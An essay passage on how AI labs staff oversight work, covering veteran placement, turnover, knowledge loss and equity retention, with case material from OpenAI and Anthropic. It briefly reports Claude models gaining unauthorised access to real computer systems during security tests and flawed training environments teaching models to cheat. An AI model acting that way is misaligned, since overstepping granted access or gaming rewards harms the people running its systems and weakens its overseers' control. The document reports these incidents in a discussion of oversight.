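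Their article promotes an OpenAI product. It also describes an early version of a 2025 model, so newer agents may need less guidance. In this case, the agent did most of the typing, while the engineers made design decisions and reviewed the work, the tasks for which a lab most needs people who know its systems. Agents had not reduced OpenAI's need for staff by the following March, when it planned to hire thousands more people, according to the Financial Times.

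## Spreading veterans across new teams

A lab with too few veterans has to decide where they will work. It can place at least one in every new team, keep most of them together in a central group that reviews everybody's work, or move them between teams every few months. The choice affects how well newcomers learn, how fast teams work, and how deeply and independently anyone checks the results.

### Embedded, central and rotating veterans

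Seeding, which means placing a veteran in every team, is probably best for teaching. Newcomers can ask questions as they arise, and the veteran sees their mistakes before they build on them. The team also works faster because it doesn't wait for an outside reviewer. However, the veteran reviews work she helped plan, and her manager usually wants it finished. If she is the only veteran there, nobody else on the team can tell when she is wrong.

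Reviewers in a central group have experienced colleagues to argue with, see the work of many teams, and do not answer to the manager whose launch they may delay. In the earlier example of the misread hacking tests, a central reviewer might have known about the fault from another team's results. But she would have seen the report only after the new engineer had finished it, and possibly without the records of individual runs. A veteran on the engineer's team could have mentioned the fault on the first day. Central review also creates queues, and newcomers learn less from being told a reviewer's decision than from watching a colleague work through one.

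Rotation spreads knowledge of each system among more people, and someone from another team may question things the team has stopped noticing. Every move takes time, though, because the veteran has to learn the new team's systems before she can review them in depth. If she moves on after four months, she may never find out whether the changes she approved caused trouble.

### Teams formed at random

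If a lab ignores tenure when it forms teams, some teams will have no veteran purely by chance. Suppose a share p of the staff are veterans and a team has n members. Each member is a newcomer with probability 1 − p, so

chance of no veteran = (1 − p)ⁿ

In a team with exactly one veteran, that person can be any of the n members, and the other n − 1 are newcomers:

chance of exactly one veteran = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

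The table applies these formulas to teams of six. In the capacity model, veterans made up 34% of the fast-growing firm when everyone took the same time to ramp up and 48% when ramp-up times varied. They made up just over 80% of the slow-growing firm.

| Veteran share | No veteran | Exactly one | At most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 8.3% | 25.5% | 33.8% |
| 48% | 2.0% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.16% |

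When the veteran share falls from 80% to 34%, teams with at most one veteran become about 200 times as common. In a lab of 5,300 people, or about 880 teams of six, roughly 70 teams would have nobody who could work unsupervised, and another 230 would have only one such person. If each newcomer takes up a quarter of a veteran's time, five newcomers need more time than one veteran has, so about a third of the teams could not fully train their newcomers and would have no veteran time left to check their work.

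Larger teams are less likely to be short of veterans. Only 5% of twelve-person teams would have one or none, but each team would contain 66 pairs of people who may need to talk, compared with 15 in a team of six. Labs also rarely assign people to teams at random. If long-serving researchers stay together while a new product group fills up with recent hires, more teams will lack a veteran than the formula predicts.

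The lab can close these gaps by placing veterans deliberately, but at 34% it has only about 1,800 of them. Putting one on each team would use about half of them, and putting two on each would use nearly all, leaving almost nobody for central review. At 80%, two per team would use 42% of the veterans.

In the capacity model with a fixed ramp-up time, the fast-growing firm has the equivalent of about 900 full-time veterans left after mentoring, however it places them. It could have 1,800 veterans who each spend half the week teaching and half on expert work in their own team, or 900 who only teach and 900 who review full time from a central team. The second arrangement should make review deeper and more independent, but few experienced engineers would be happy to teach all week for long.

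### Breaking up familiar teams

Spreading veterans across new teams also separates people who know how to work with one another. Six veterans who have worked together for years make up 15 pairs of experienced collaborators. If a lab puts each of them on a different six-person team whose members are all strangers to one another, none of the 90 pairs on those teams will have worked together before.

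Researchers have linked this kind of familiarity to performance in software and medicine. In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) used records from an Indian software services firm where team membership often changed between projects. They separated members' experience of working together from their experience in particular roles, and found that teams whose members had worked together more performed better. *Studying the Performance of Fluid Teams*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier version of the paper, concludes that companies should form teams from people who have worked together and give managers roles they already know.

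In a blog post, Schneiderman (2013) describes a study in which Huckman's group examined more than 100 software projects. Teams with the most experience working together had the best quality and on-time delivery, ahead of teams with the most individual experience. If the same holds in an AI lab, a team of impressive recent hires may do worse than one would expect from its members' careers.

People often gain skill and familiarity with their teammates at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one improves performance. To separate them, Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005), in *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, measured three kinds of experience at a teaching hospital: each person's own, the whole hospital's, and team members' experience with one another. They related each kind to the time a team took to replace a joint, holding the other two constant. Teams whose members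 had worked together more tended to finish faster.

*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2015) describes an extreme case, a surgeon who performs more than 550 knee replacements a year, 2.5 times as many as the next most productive surgeon at his hospital. He has two dedicated teams in adjoining operating rooms, including nurses who have worked with him for 18 years. He also uses only one brand of artificial knee and has introduced dozens of other time-saving techniques, so nobody can say how much of his speed comes from his teams. But he says few of the techniques would be practical without them.

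These results favour keeping veterans together, but they apply only partly to oversight. Managers may keep successful teams intact and break up poor ones, which would make familiar teams look better even if familiarity had no effect. Surgeons and programmers also have fairly clear signs of success, such as a short operation or a project finished on time, whereas a reviewer who misses a danger can look efficient for months. People who know one another well may trust each other's work too readily and miss the same problems.

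How team members come to know one another also seems to matter. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, by Staats, one of the three researchers on the 2009 study, analysed every software project that a large Indian firm completed over three years. Experience working together at the same site helped significantly more than experience working together from different sites. A manager's familiarity with the staff also had different effects from the staff's familiarity with one another. A central reviewer who knows a team only through written comments may therefore benefit less from that familiarity than a veteran who sits with the team.

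Some evidence also supports rotation. Huckman and Staats found in *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams* that when a project's tasks changed, teams did better if individual members had varied experience. Differences in experience between members, such as one veteran among five newcomers, did not have this benefit. Labs change their models and tools often, so people who have worked on several systems should be especially useful.

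A lab can preserve more of a team's familiarity during rotation by moving one person at a time. If six people have all worked together and one is replaced by a stranger, 10 of the 15 familiar pairs remain, compared with 6 if two are replaced at once.

Moving people in groups may also help. Schneiderman summarises a study, led by Boris Groysberg, of more than 1,000 financial analysts. Star analysts who changed firms took an average of at least five years to regain their status unless their teams moved with them. Those who moved alone had a 5% chance of reaching the top ranking, compared with 10% for those who brought their teams. But better analysts may simply find it easier to bring their teams, and moving within a lab is less disruptive than changing employer. Still, it is probably better to start a new team with two veterans who already know each other than with two who don't.

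### Army divisions built around cadres

The US Army seeded new units on a much larger scale during the Second World War. It had 36 divisions by the end of 1941 and activated another 55 over the next two years. *The Building and Training of Infantry Divisions*, Wiley's official Army history, describes a plan of January 1942 under which each new infantry division began with a cadre of 172 officers and 1,190 enlisted men from an existing "parent" division. Another 452 officers joined them, many straight from officer schools, followed by 13,425 recruits. The cadre therefore made up about 9% of the division, roughly half the share of one veteran in a team of six.

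The Army made up for some of this through preparation. It chose the cadre two to three months before the division formally existed. Officers of the parent division trained the enlisted men for their new jobs, and the new commander took a month's course at the Army's staff school. Once training began, instructors usually studied at night what they had to teach the next day. Training before large-scale manoeuvres lasted 44 weeks, and later 35. By autumn 1942 the cadre had grown to 216 officers and 1,460 men, partly because the first new divisions had been short of clerks and mechanics.

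The plan required commanders to give away some of their best people, and many did not want to. One regimental commander wrote in March 1943 that he wanted the cadre he supplied to be good, but would avoid sending his best officers if he could. Another, who had received a cadre, complained that about half of the men were castoffs, including a 61-year-old corporal and men pulled out of the guardhouse. He had to teach some of the sergeants to turn left and right. Army headquarters checked selections closely, and Wiley concludes that most of the men were very good. A lab that asks managers to nominate veterans for a new team can expect them to be tempted to keep their best people.

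Parent divisions suffered even when the cadre system worked. In July 1942, inspectors found that the 28th Division had 440 of its 706 authorised officers, and 106 of those were away on other duties. Sergeants and corporals commanded most of the platoons. Many of the best officers had left in cadres for new units, and the remaining company officers were too inexperienced to instruct their men properly.

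Besides supplying cadres, divisions lost men to units about to go overseas, to casualty replacement and to officer or specialist training. The 30th Division shrank from 12,400 men to 3,000 between June and August 1942 as other units took its men. Later, in one regiment of the 65th Division, officer turnover reached about 150%, and some platoons had sixteen leaders in succession before the division went overseas. Divisions that received replacements at different times had to run several training programmes at once, which strained their already scarce instructors.

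General Ben Lear, who led one of the Army's training commands, repeatedly urged headquarters to take many men from a few units rather than a few men from many units. The heavily reduced units could then start training again while the others continued undisturbed. His superior, General Lesley McNair, agreed in principle but doubted it was practical, because demands for men kept changing.

Counting working pairs gives Lear's argument some support. If a lab takes one person from each of six familiar six-person teams, it breaks 30 pairs, and the six people who form the new team may be strangers. If it moves one team whole, it breaks none. But unlike a division still in training, which could start again without anyone outside it noticing, a lab's team usually runs software that other people depend on. Moving the entire team would leave that software with nobody who understands it.

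Labs could copy another of the Army's remedies more easily. From autumn 1942, new divisions received 15% more men than they needed, so that they could later supply a cadre without stopping to train replacements. A lab that expects to split a team in a year could hire and train the extra people first. It would have to pay them before they were needed, and its veterans would have to spend time training them.

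The Army combined seeding with rotation and central review. Between June and October 1943 it gave twelve senior posts in divisions at home to generals who had served overseas. From September 1944, Lear, who by then commanded all the Army's ground forces at home, took two planeloads of inspectors on each visit instead of one. They examined a division for two or three days and, before leaving, told its commanders what they had found. Earlier inspectors had sent written reports from Washington, and Wiley thinks the meetings made a greater impression.

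Wiley credits the training programme with the performance of the 85th and 88th Divisions in their first battles in Italy. *Draftee Division*, a case study of the 88th, calls it perhaps the most highly regarded of the divisions made up of draftees. But after some commanders did badly in Normandy, the Army withheld promotion from brigadiers in charge of new divisions until they had proved themselves in combat.

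The record shows that a small, well-prepared core group can train a very large number of newcomers, at least with most of a year free of other duties and a common set of manuals. A 9% share may not be enough at a lab, where teams have to do their normal work while they train and the manuals go out of date.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams

OpenAI has twice dissolved a team with "alignment" in its name, meaning the work of making AI systems act as people intend. The first was Superalignment, which focused on long-term risks. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. According to a timeline in Creati.ai's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026), other research units absorbed its functions. Because the team also lost its leaders, the effects of spreading its members out would be hard to separate from those of the resignations.

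The second case, in February 2026, involved fewer people. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the others were doing similar work in their new roles but could not say exactly where they had gone.

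It is unclear how much oversight the mission alignment team did. Creati.ai says the team was meant to ensure that AI systems robustly follow human intent and remain open to audit. Platformer says OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted by Ftrain, called it a team for communicating that mission to the public and employees. If the last two descriptions are right, the change may have had little effect on how OpenAI checks its models.

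In *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, Çıtak (2026) links the two cases and says that OpenAI is integrating safety and mission work into its wider research and product organisation. As with seeding, the argument for this is that specialists can influence a project while its plans are still open. But seven people in seven teams lose daily contact with one another, and each may have a manager with other priorities. A separate team also makes it easier for outsiders to see how many people do the work and who is responsible for it. The spokesperson did not say whether OpenAI placed these people where they were needed or wherever there was room.

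OpenAI has broken up specialist teams, but there appear to be no public data on how the speed, depth or independence of review changed after either decision. These cases therefore don't show whether oversight got better or worse as a result.

### Anthropic's temporary reassignments

Anthropic moved far more people in 2026, though only temporarily. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

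Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its use of AI agents had outgrown older access controls, and it was adding computing systems quickly. During the drive, staff reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default and extended monitoring.

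The 150 would be about 9% of the 1,680 engineers whom the LinkedIn analysis in Machine Heart counted in June. Anthropic does not say how long the 150 had worked there, but if they were typical of that group, about half had joined within the previous ten months. Even the longest-serving would have had to learn security work, but they already knew the products they were protecting. That knowledge may be the main advantage of reassigning existing staff over hiring security specialists.

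The drive did not prevent a serious failure elsewhere. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. An outside organisation's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but acknowledges that the spring's work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run.

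In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar points out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The criticism is fair about detection, but it is not evidence that reassigning the engineers was a mistake. They were working on a different problem, and Anthropic's own systems might have been easier to attack without the drive. Anthropic lists the measures it completed but gives no before-and-after figures for breaches, detection times or review quality, so outsiders cannot tell how much the moves achieved. It also does not report what happened to the products that lost their engineers.

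The same post describes a shortage of central reviewers. Anthropic trains models partly in reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks that reward a model for success. Faulty environments can teach the model to cheat. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and a human had to judge every one that the automatic checks flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month. Its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software while the people who had made the environments each tested and repaired their own. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

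Some flawed environments still got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic does not say whether those reviewers were new or experienced. It is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning and expects reviewers to work more closely with the people who built the environments.

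## What is lost when experienced staff leave

An experienced employee who moves to another team can still answer questions from her old colleagues. If she resigns, they lose that help at once, and they may not discover what she knew until something breaks.

### What a veteran takes with her

In the example of the misread hacking tests, a colleague who had seen the same fault two models earlier would have recognised it. Someone who has run test software for years has seen hundreds of faults, and neither she nor her manager can tell which ones will return and should be written down before she leaves. She also remembers things that left no trace in the software, such as a safeguard the team tried and abandoned. Rigby and colleagues write that when developers leave, a project loses their knowledge of the decisions they made, and that earlier research found the people who inherit their code less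 productive and more likely to make mistakes (abstract reproduced in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, 2021, on It Will Never Work in Theory, a site that reviews software research).

When an experienced employee leaves, the lab also loses her working relationships, including those with other teams. These matter most during an incident, when someone has to know whom to call and whether that person's first guess is usually right.

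The authority to object is harder to replace. A reviewer who delayed a launch last year and turned out to be right can probably delay another with a short message. Her successor may have the same title and formal powers, but both he and a product manager under pressure have less reason to trust his judgment.

Finally, the lab loses a teacher. In the capacity model, the departure of an experienced employee can leave up to four newcomers, plus the employee's replacement, without anyone to train them.

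### Why tenure figures understate the loss

The fast-growing firm in the capacity model has 5,300 staff, of whom about 1,780 are veterans. Suppose 100 of those veterans leave unexpectedly and the firm replaces them with newcomers. Median tenure falls by about 12 days, from 7.6 months to 7.2. But the firm has lost the working time of 100 veterans and needs another 25 veterans' worth of time to train the replacements. Its oversight capacity drops by 14%, from about 900 full-time veterans to about 780, although fewer than 2% of the staff have changed. If 100 newcomers had left instead, capacity would have stayed the same at first.

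The model treats veterans as interchangeable, so it can understate the loss. At an annual exit rate of 0.10, about two of the roughly 230 randomly formed teams with only one veteran would lose that person each month.

The timing of departures also affects what is lost. LSE Business Review's *Companies face special challenges when employee departures pick up speed* (2015) argues that managers should watch how quickly people leave as well as the average turnover rate. If the six members of a review group leave one at a time over three years, the others can train each replacement, but nobody is left to do so if all six leave in the same month to start a company. The three-year average is the same in both cases.

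### Knowledge that decays

Economists have tried to measure how fast organisations forget. The usual starting point is the learning curve, on which the cost of making something falls as the total number made so far rises. A firm's total output can only go up, so a simple learning curve assumes that it never forgets. To relax this, researchers let part of the old knowledge disappear each month:

knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + this month's output

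λ is the share of a firm's knowledge that carries over from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no knowledge is lost. At an illustrative value of 0.9, a firm that stopped producing would have only 28% of its current knowledge left after a year.

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) used data from American shipyards of the Second World War. It found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, so total past output significantly overstates how much of it lasts. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) applied the idea to aircraft production.

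Both sets of results have been challenged. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, re-examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the war. Output per worker had risen, but he found that much of the rise coincided with more equipment per worker and lower quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. If new equipment and worse welding account for some of the apparent learning, estimates of how fast the yards forgot are also doubtful. A lab that judged its reviewers by how many releases they cleared could similarly mistake falling standards for experience.

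The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes economists' research on strikes at the makers of two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011. Production workers were away and could forget their skills, but supervisors and managers stayed and took their places on the line. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then quickly returned to their usual level. The economists' explanation is that an organisation loses less knowledge if its managers know how production works.

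Evidence from the strike suggests that a firm can do without much of its workforce for a while if the people who understand the whole process remain. This supports keeping those people in particular, but it is evidence against rapid forgetting in general. The strikers also came back, however, which people who resign from an AI lab seldom do. None of this research separates knowledge that left with employees from knowledge that went out of date while they stayed, and the latter loss may be large at a lab that changes its models every few months.

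### Departures, arrivals and software defects

Software allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare defects in parts of a program that lost staff with defects in parts that did not. Audris Mockus made this comparison in 2010 for a large project at the telecommunications company Avaya. According to Aranda's summary in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), recent departures were associated with a higher probability that customers would report defects, while arrivals were not. The code's technical complexity mattered more, but measures of organisational change still explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

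The arrival of newcomers may have appeared harmless because they started on simple tasks. A lab can protect itself this way only while it has enough veterans to do the difficult work. In a team of five newcomers and one veteran, some of the newcomers will have to do it. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?* (2011) describes a study by Meneely and colleagues that is consistent with this. Adding people was associated with better software later on, but adding them faster than in previous months was associated with worse software.

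Two later studies did not reproduce Mockus's result. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied his model to Google's Chrome browser and found that directories with more leavers or more joiners had fewer defects, which they called unexpected. Chrome's team was growing quickly, whereas Avaya had been laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, so in that respect Chrome looks more like an AI lab. But they adjusted for the number of people who had worked on each directory, which rises as people come and go. More co-owners and less expertise were both associated with more defects, so the adjustment may have hidden some of the harm from turnover.

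Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, found almost the reverse of Mockus's result. For each module in five open-source projects, they compared who had changed it over two consecutive six-month periods with how many bug fixes it later needed for its size. Modules where newcomers had been most active needed more fixes, and the link was statistically clear in three projects. Leavers' activity had no clear link to fixes in any project. But the activity of people who stayed was also linked to more fixes in four projects, so part of the explanation may be that busy modules need more of them. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these effects but could not.

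Together, the studies do not establish that an average departure makes software worse, but they are less informative about rare failures. A module can run for years without meeting the one condition that only a former employee knew about, so a six-month comparison would show no harm from her departure. Oversight failures can also be harder to notice than ordinary defects, since users tend to report a broken button but may never notice a dangerous capability that a test missed.

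### How far procedures can replace people

Turnover does little harm to some work. Ton and Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, analysed 48 months of data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's standard procedures, and rising turnover did no measurable damage where managers enforced those procedures strictly.

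Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks. Oversight includes many such tasks, for example running a fixed set of tests, checking who has access to a system, and confirming that a release has the required approvals. A lab could protect these tasks against resignations by writing them down and requiring staff to follow the instructions. But written instructions would not have helped the newcomer who misread the hacking tests, because the procedure depended on something that had changed in the new model.

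### The case for some turnover

The best-known argument that staff turnover can be too low comes from a computer simulation by the organisation theorist James March, in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). His simulated organisation faces a list of yes-or-no questions about the world. Each employee has an answer, or no opinion, on every question. The organisation also has official answers, which March called its code. In every round, employees adopt some of the official answers, and the official answers shift towards the majority view among employees who have more right answers than the code. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even if some of the shared answers are wrong.

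March then let employees leave at random and replaced them with people whose answers were random. Moderate turnover improved the code if employees picked up the official answers quickly. If they learned slowly, enough disagreement survived without turnover, and departures mostly did harm.

Newcomers can help an organization even when they know less than its veterans. Suppose there are 30 questions and the code, the organization's set of official answers, is right about 21 of them. A veteran who has adopted the whole code is also right about 21, but she cannot correct any of its 9 errors. A newcomer who is equally likely to answer yes, answer no or have no opinion is right about only 10 questions, but on average 3 of those are among the 9 errors. The code is updated only from people who are right about more questions than it is, so he becomes useful once he has learned most of the official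 answers but still holds some of his own. With too much turnover, few people reach that stage.

March also ran a version in which the true answers changed over time. Without turnover, the organisation fell behind because everybody agreed on outdated answers. This fits AI labs well, since a belief about what models cannot do may be false a year later.

Other assumptions in the model fit safety work badly. Once everyone in the model agrees with the code, meaning the organization's official answers, nothing is lost when someone leaves, because the code already contains everything that person believed. In a lab, the most valuable veterans hold beliefs that the official answers leave out. The model also reliably identifies the people who are right, whereas a lab may not learn for months, if ever, which reviewer judged an AI model correctly. It assumes that training takes no resources and that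 every error does equal harm. It also assumes that newcomers hold random beliefs, which real newcomers do not, especially when labs hire so many of them from one another.

Labs already have many newcomers, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they need more exits. In March's model, the organisation stayed the same size, so someone had to leave before anyone could join. At Anthropic's estimated growth and exit rates, only about one hire in eleven replaces someone who has left. The other ten would bring in new ideas even if nobody resigned. March's argument applies better to a small, stable group within a lab, such as a central review team whose members have agreed with one another for years. Rotating one member out would give the group a fresh view without the lab losing anyone.

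Field evidence for an ideal level of turnover is limited. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) compared 30 divisions of one agency and found that, for tasks with strict rules, performance was best at moderate turnover. Ton and Huckman found no harm from turnover in strictly run stores. Both results indicate that rules protect performance from turnover, but only the agency study suggests that some turnover improves it.

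### Veterans who accept bad practice

Long service can also make people tolerate things they should object to. In the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, and they gradually came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A reviewer at an AI lab who has dismissed forty false alarms may dismiss the next warning without reading it properly, and a newcomer might be the one to question the dismissal.

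Experience both helped and hurt at Challenger, though. On the night before the launch, engineers who knew the seals well argued against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Newcomers, by contrast, cannot remember stricter practice, so they tend to accept whatever they find as normal. At a lab with a median tenure of eight months, most staff arrived after a year-old shortcut was introduced, so fast growth may help bad habits become established.

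Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, according to three former employees and two people familiar with the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Five mostly anonymous accounts are weak evidence about a company of more than 5,000 people, and they concern growth more than departures.

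### Who has left, and why

The best-known departures vary widely in tenure, and the table lists the longest-serving people first. FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, is the source for most of the Google researchers' new employers, so those entries are less certain than the rest. Times are approximate.

| Who | Lab they left | Role there | Time there | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
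| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat | Google | Senior engineers and researchers | Over 25 years | Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google | Senior researchers | Over 10 years | Discovery Loop |
| David Silver | Google DeepMind | Head of reinforcement learning | Over 10 years | Ineffable Intelligence |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | AlphaFold researcher | Over 8 years | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Chief scientist | Over 8 years | Safe Superintelligence |
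| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Joint head of Superalignment | 3 years | Anthropic |
| Ross Nordeen | xAI | Co-founder | 3 years | Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI | Model training | Over 2½ years | Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Model training, then safety | 4 months | Resigned without naming a new employer |

If ramp-up takes one year, everyone listed here except Coxon at Anthropic was a veteran of the lab they left. Only Sutskever and Leike led safety teams, but the others also mattered to oversight, because people who built a lab's computing systems know what it can safely switch off in an emergency. The list is biased towards famous people, since an engineer who has maintained a lab's test software for four years can leave without any newspaper reporting it.

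Leike explained his departure from OpenAI in May 2024, when he wrote on X that safety culture there had taken a back seat to products. Sutskever left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. He did not say when he left that he shared Leike's concerns, but many people inferred it, partly because he had voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

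After an earlier group exit from OpenAI, seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former staff told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally. These are other people's accounts of the founders' motives.

Nordeen, who helped found Elon Musk's xAI in 2023, joined Anthropic in May 2026. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that he said he wanted to "focus on compute". He also praised his former team and said that he and Anthropic shared a similar vision. Departing executives usually praise the company they are leaving, so his comments explain what attracted him to Anthropic better than why he left xAI. FutureSearch gives no reasons for the Google departures. Money, independence and frustration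 with a large company are all plausible guesses.

Coxon gave the fullest explanation for leaving. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, and had switched from training models to safety research only a week before resigning.

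Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but warned that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. That makes a financial motive for his resignation less likely, although he still held shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

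After four months at Anthropic, Coxon can have known only a little about its systems and past failures, so the company probably lost less local knowledge when he left than OpenAI did when he left there earlier. Anthropic did lose someone willing to object, but others with similar views stayed. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing highly capable models, said commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead. Coxon's resignation drew far more public attention to these concerns, but Hubinger and Marks can still raise them inside the company when it decides whether to train or release a model.

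## Pay, vesting and other means of keeping staff

AI labs pay people partly in shares that they earn only by staying. If the share price rises quickly, resigning can cost an employee many times their salary. But once they have earned the shares and can sell them, they may be rich enough not to need the job.

### How shares hold people

A lab usually grants a new employee a fixed number of shares when it hires her. They become her property in instalments, often over four years, under a schedule called vesting. If she resigns, she keeps the shares that have vested and forfeits the others, so

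value lost by leaving = unvested shares × current share price

Start-ups often instead grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed exercise price. The value an employee loses by leaving is the number of unvested options times the difference between the share price and the exercise price.

Suppose an engineer receives 40,000 shares worth $10 each, and a quarter of them vest at the end of each year. The share price rises to $30 during her first year and stays there.

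| Time since the grant | Vested | Lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1 year | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| 1 year | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 2 years | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 3 years | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 years | $1,200,000 | $0 |

If a rival lab offers her a new $400,000 grant after one year, the grant will not cover the $900,000 in unvested shares she would lose by leaving. After three years, the same offer is worth more than the shares she would give up, although she would need another four years to earn all of it. Her employer can also grant her more shares, but at $30 each, $400,000 buys only a third as many as before. Once her first grant has fully vested, the shares vesting each year will fall in value from $300,000 to $100,000 unless the price rises again.

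Shares also give staff less reason to stay if the price falls. If the price had dropped back to $10 after her first year, she would lose only $300,000 by leaving. A serious safety failure could cause such a fall, so shares may be least effective at keeping staff when a lab most needs people who understand its systems.

While the lab is private, she may be unable to sell even her vested shares. People with options often have only about three months after resigning to buy their shares, and they may owe tax on the gain before they can sell any. A stock-market listing removes most of this difficulty. After two years the engineer would still lose $600,000 by leaving, but she would also have $600,000 to spend. A much larger sum, such as $30 million, might change her plans even if $600,000 did not.

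### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

Shares are probably a large part of Anthropic's current pay too. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts the cost per person at more than $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. By comparison, the highest base salary advertised for its "staff" software engineers, a senior grade, was $850,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

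The $44 million average is far above what a typical employee has. Mint reports estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, 2,800 held more than $10 million and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. By these estimates, the median would be a little over $10 million.

Sacra, a research firm, counted only vested holdings and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. If both estimates are roughly right, more than 2,000 employees would be millionaires only if they stayed. But both firms relied on models because Anthropic's filing does not disclose what individuals own.

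The filing gives firmer totals for options. The Business Times reports that holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion, or 39%, still depended on holders staying.

Employees' gains depend mostly on when they joined. Options that Anthropic granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, compared with $1.30 for those granted in 2024. Weinberg calculated in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee awarded options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million once they vested. By August 2026, the holdings of people who joined in late 2025 had grown about fivefold, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026).

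A junior employee who joined early can be much richer than a senior one who joined just before the company's stock market listing. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job that involved managing calendars and expense claims, and told applicants that equity would be a major part of their pay.

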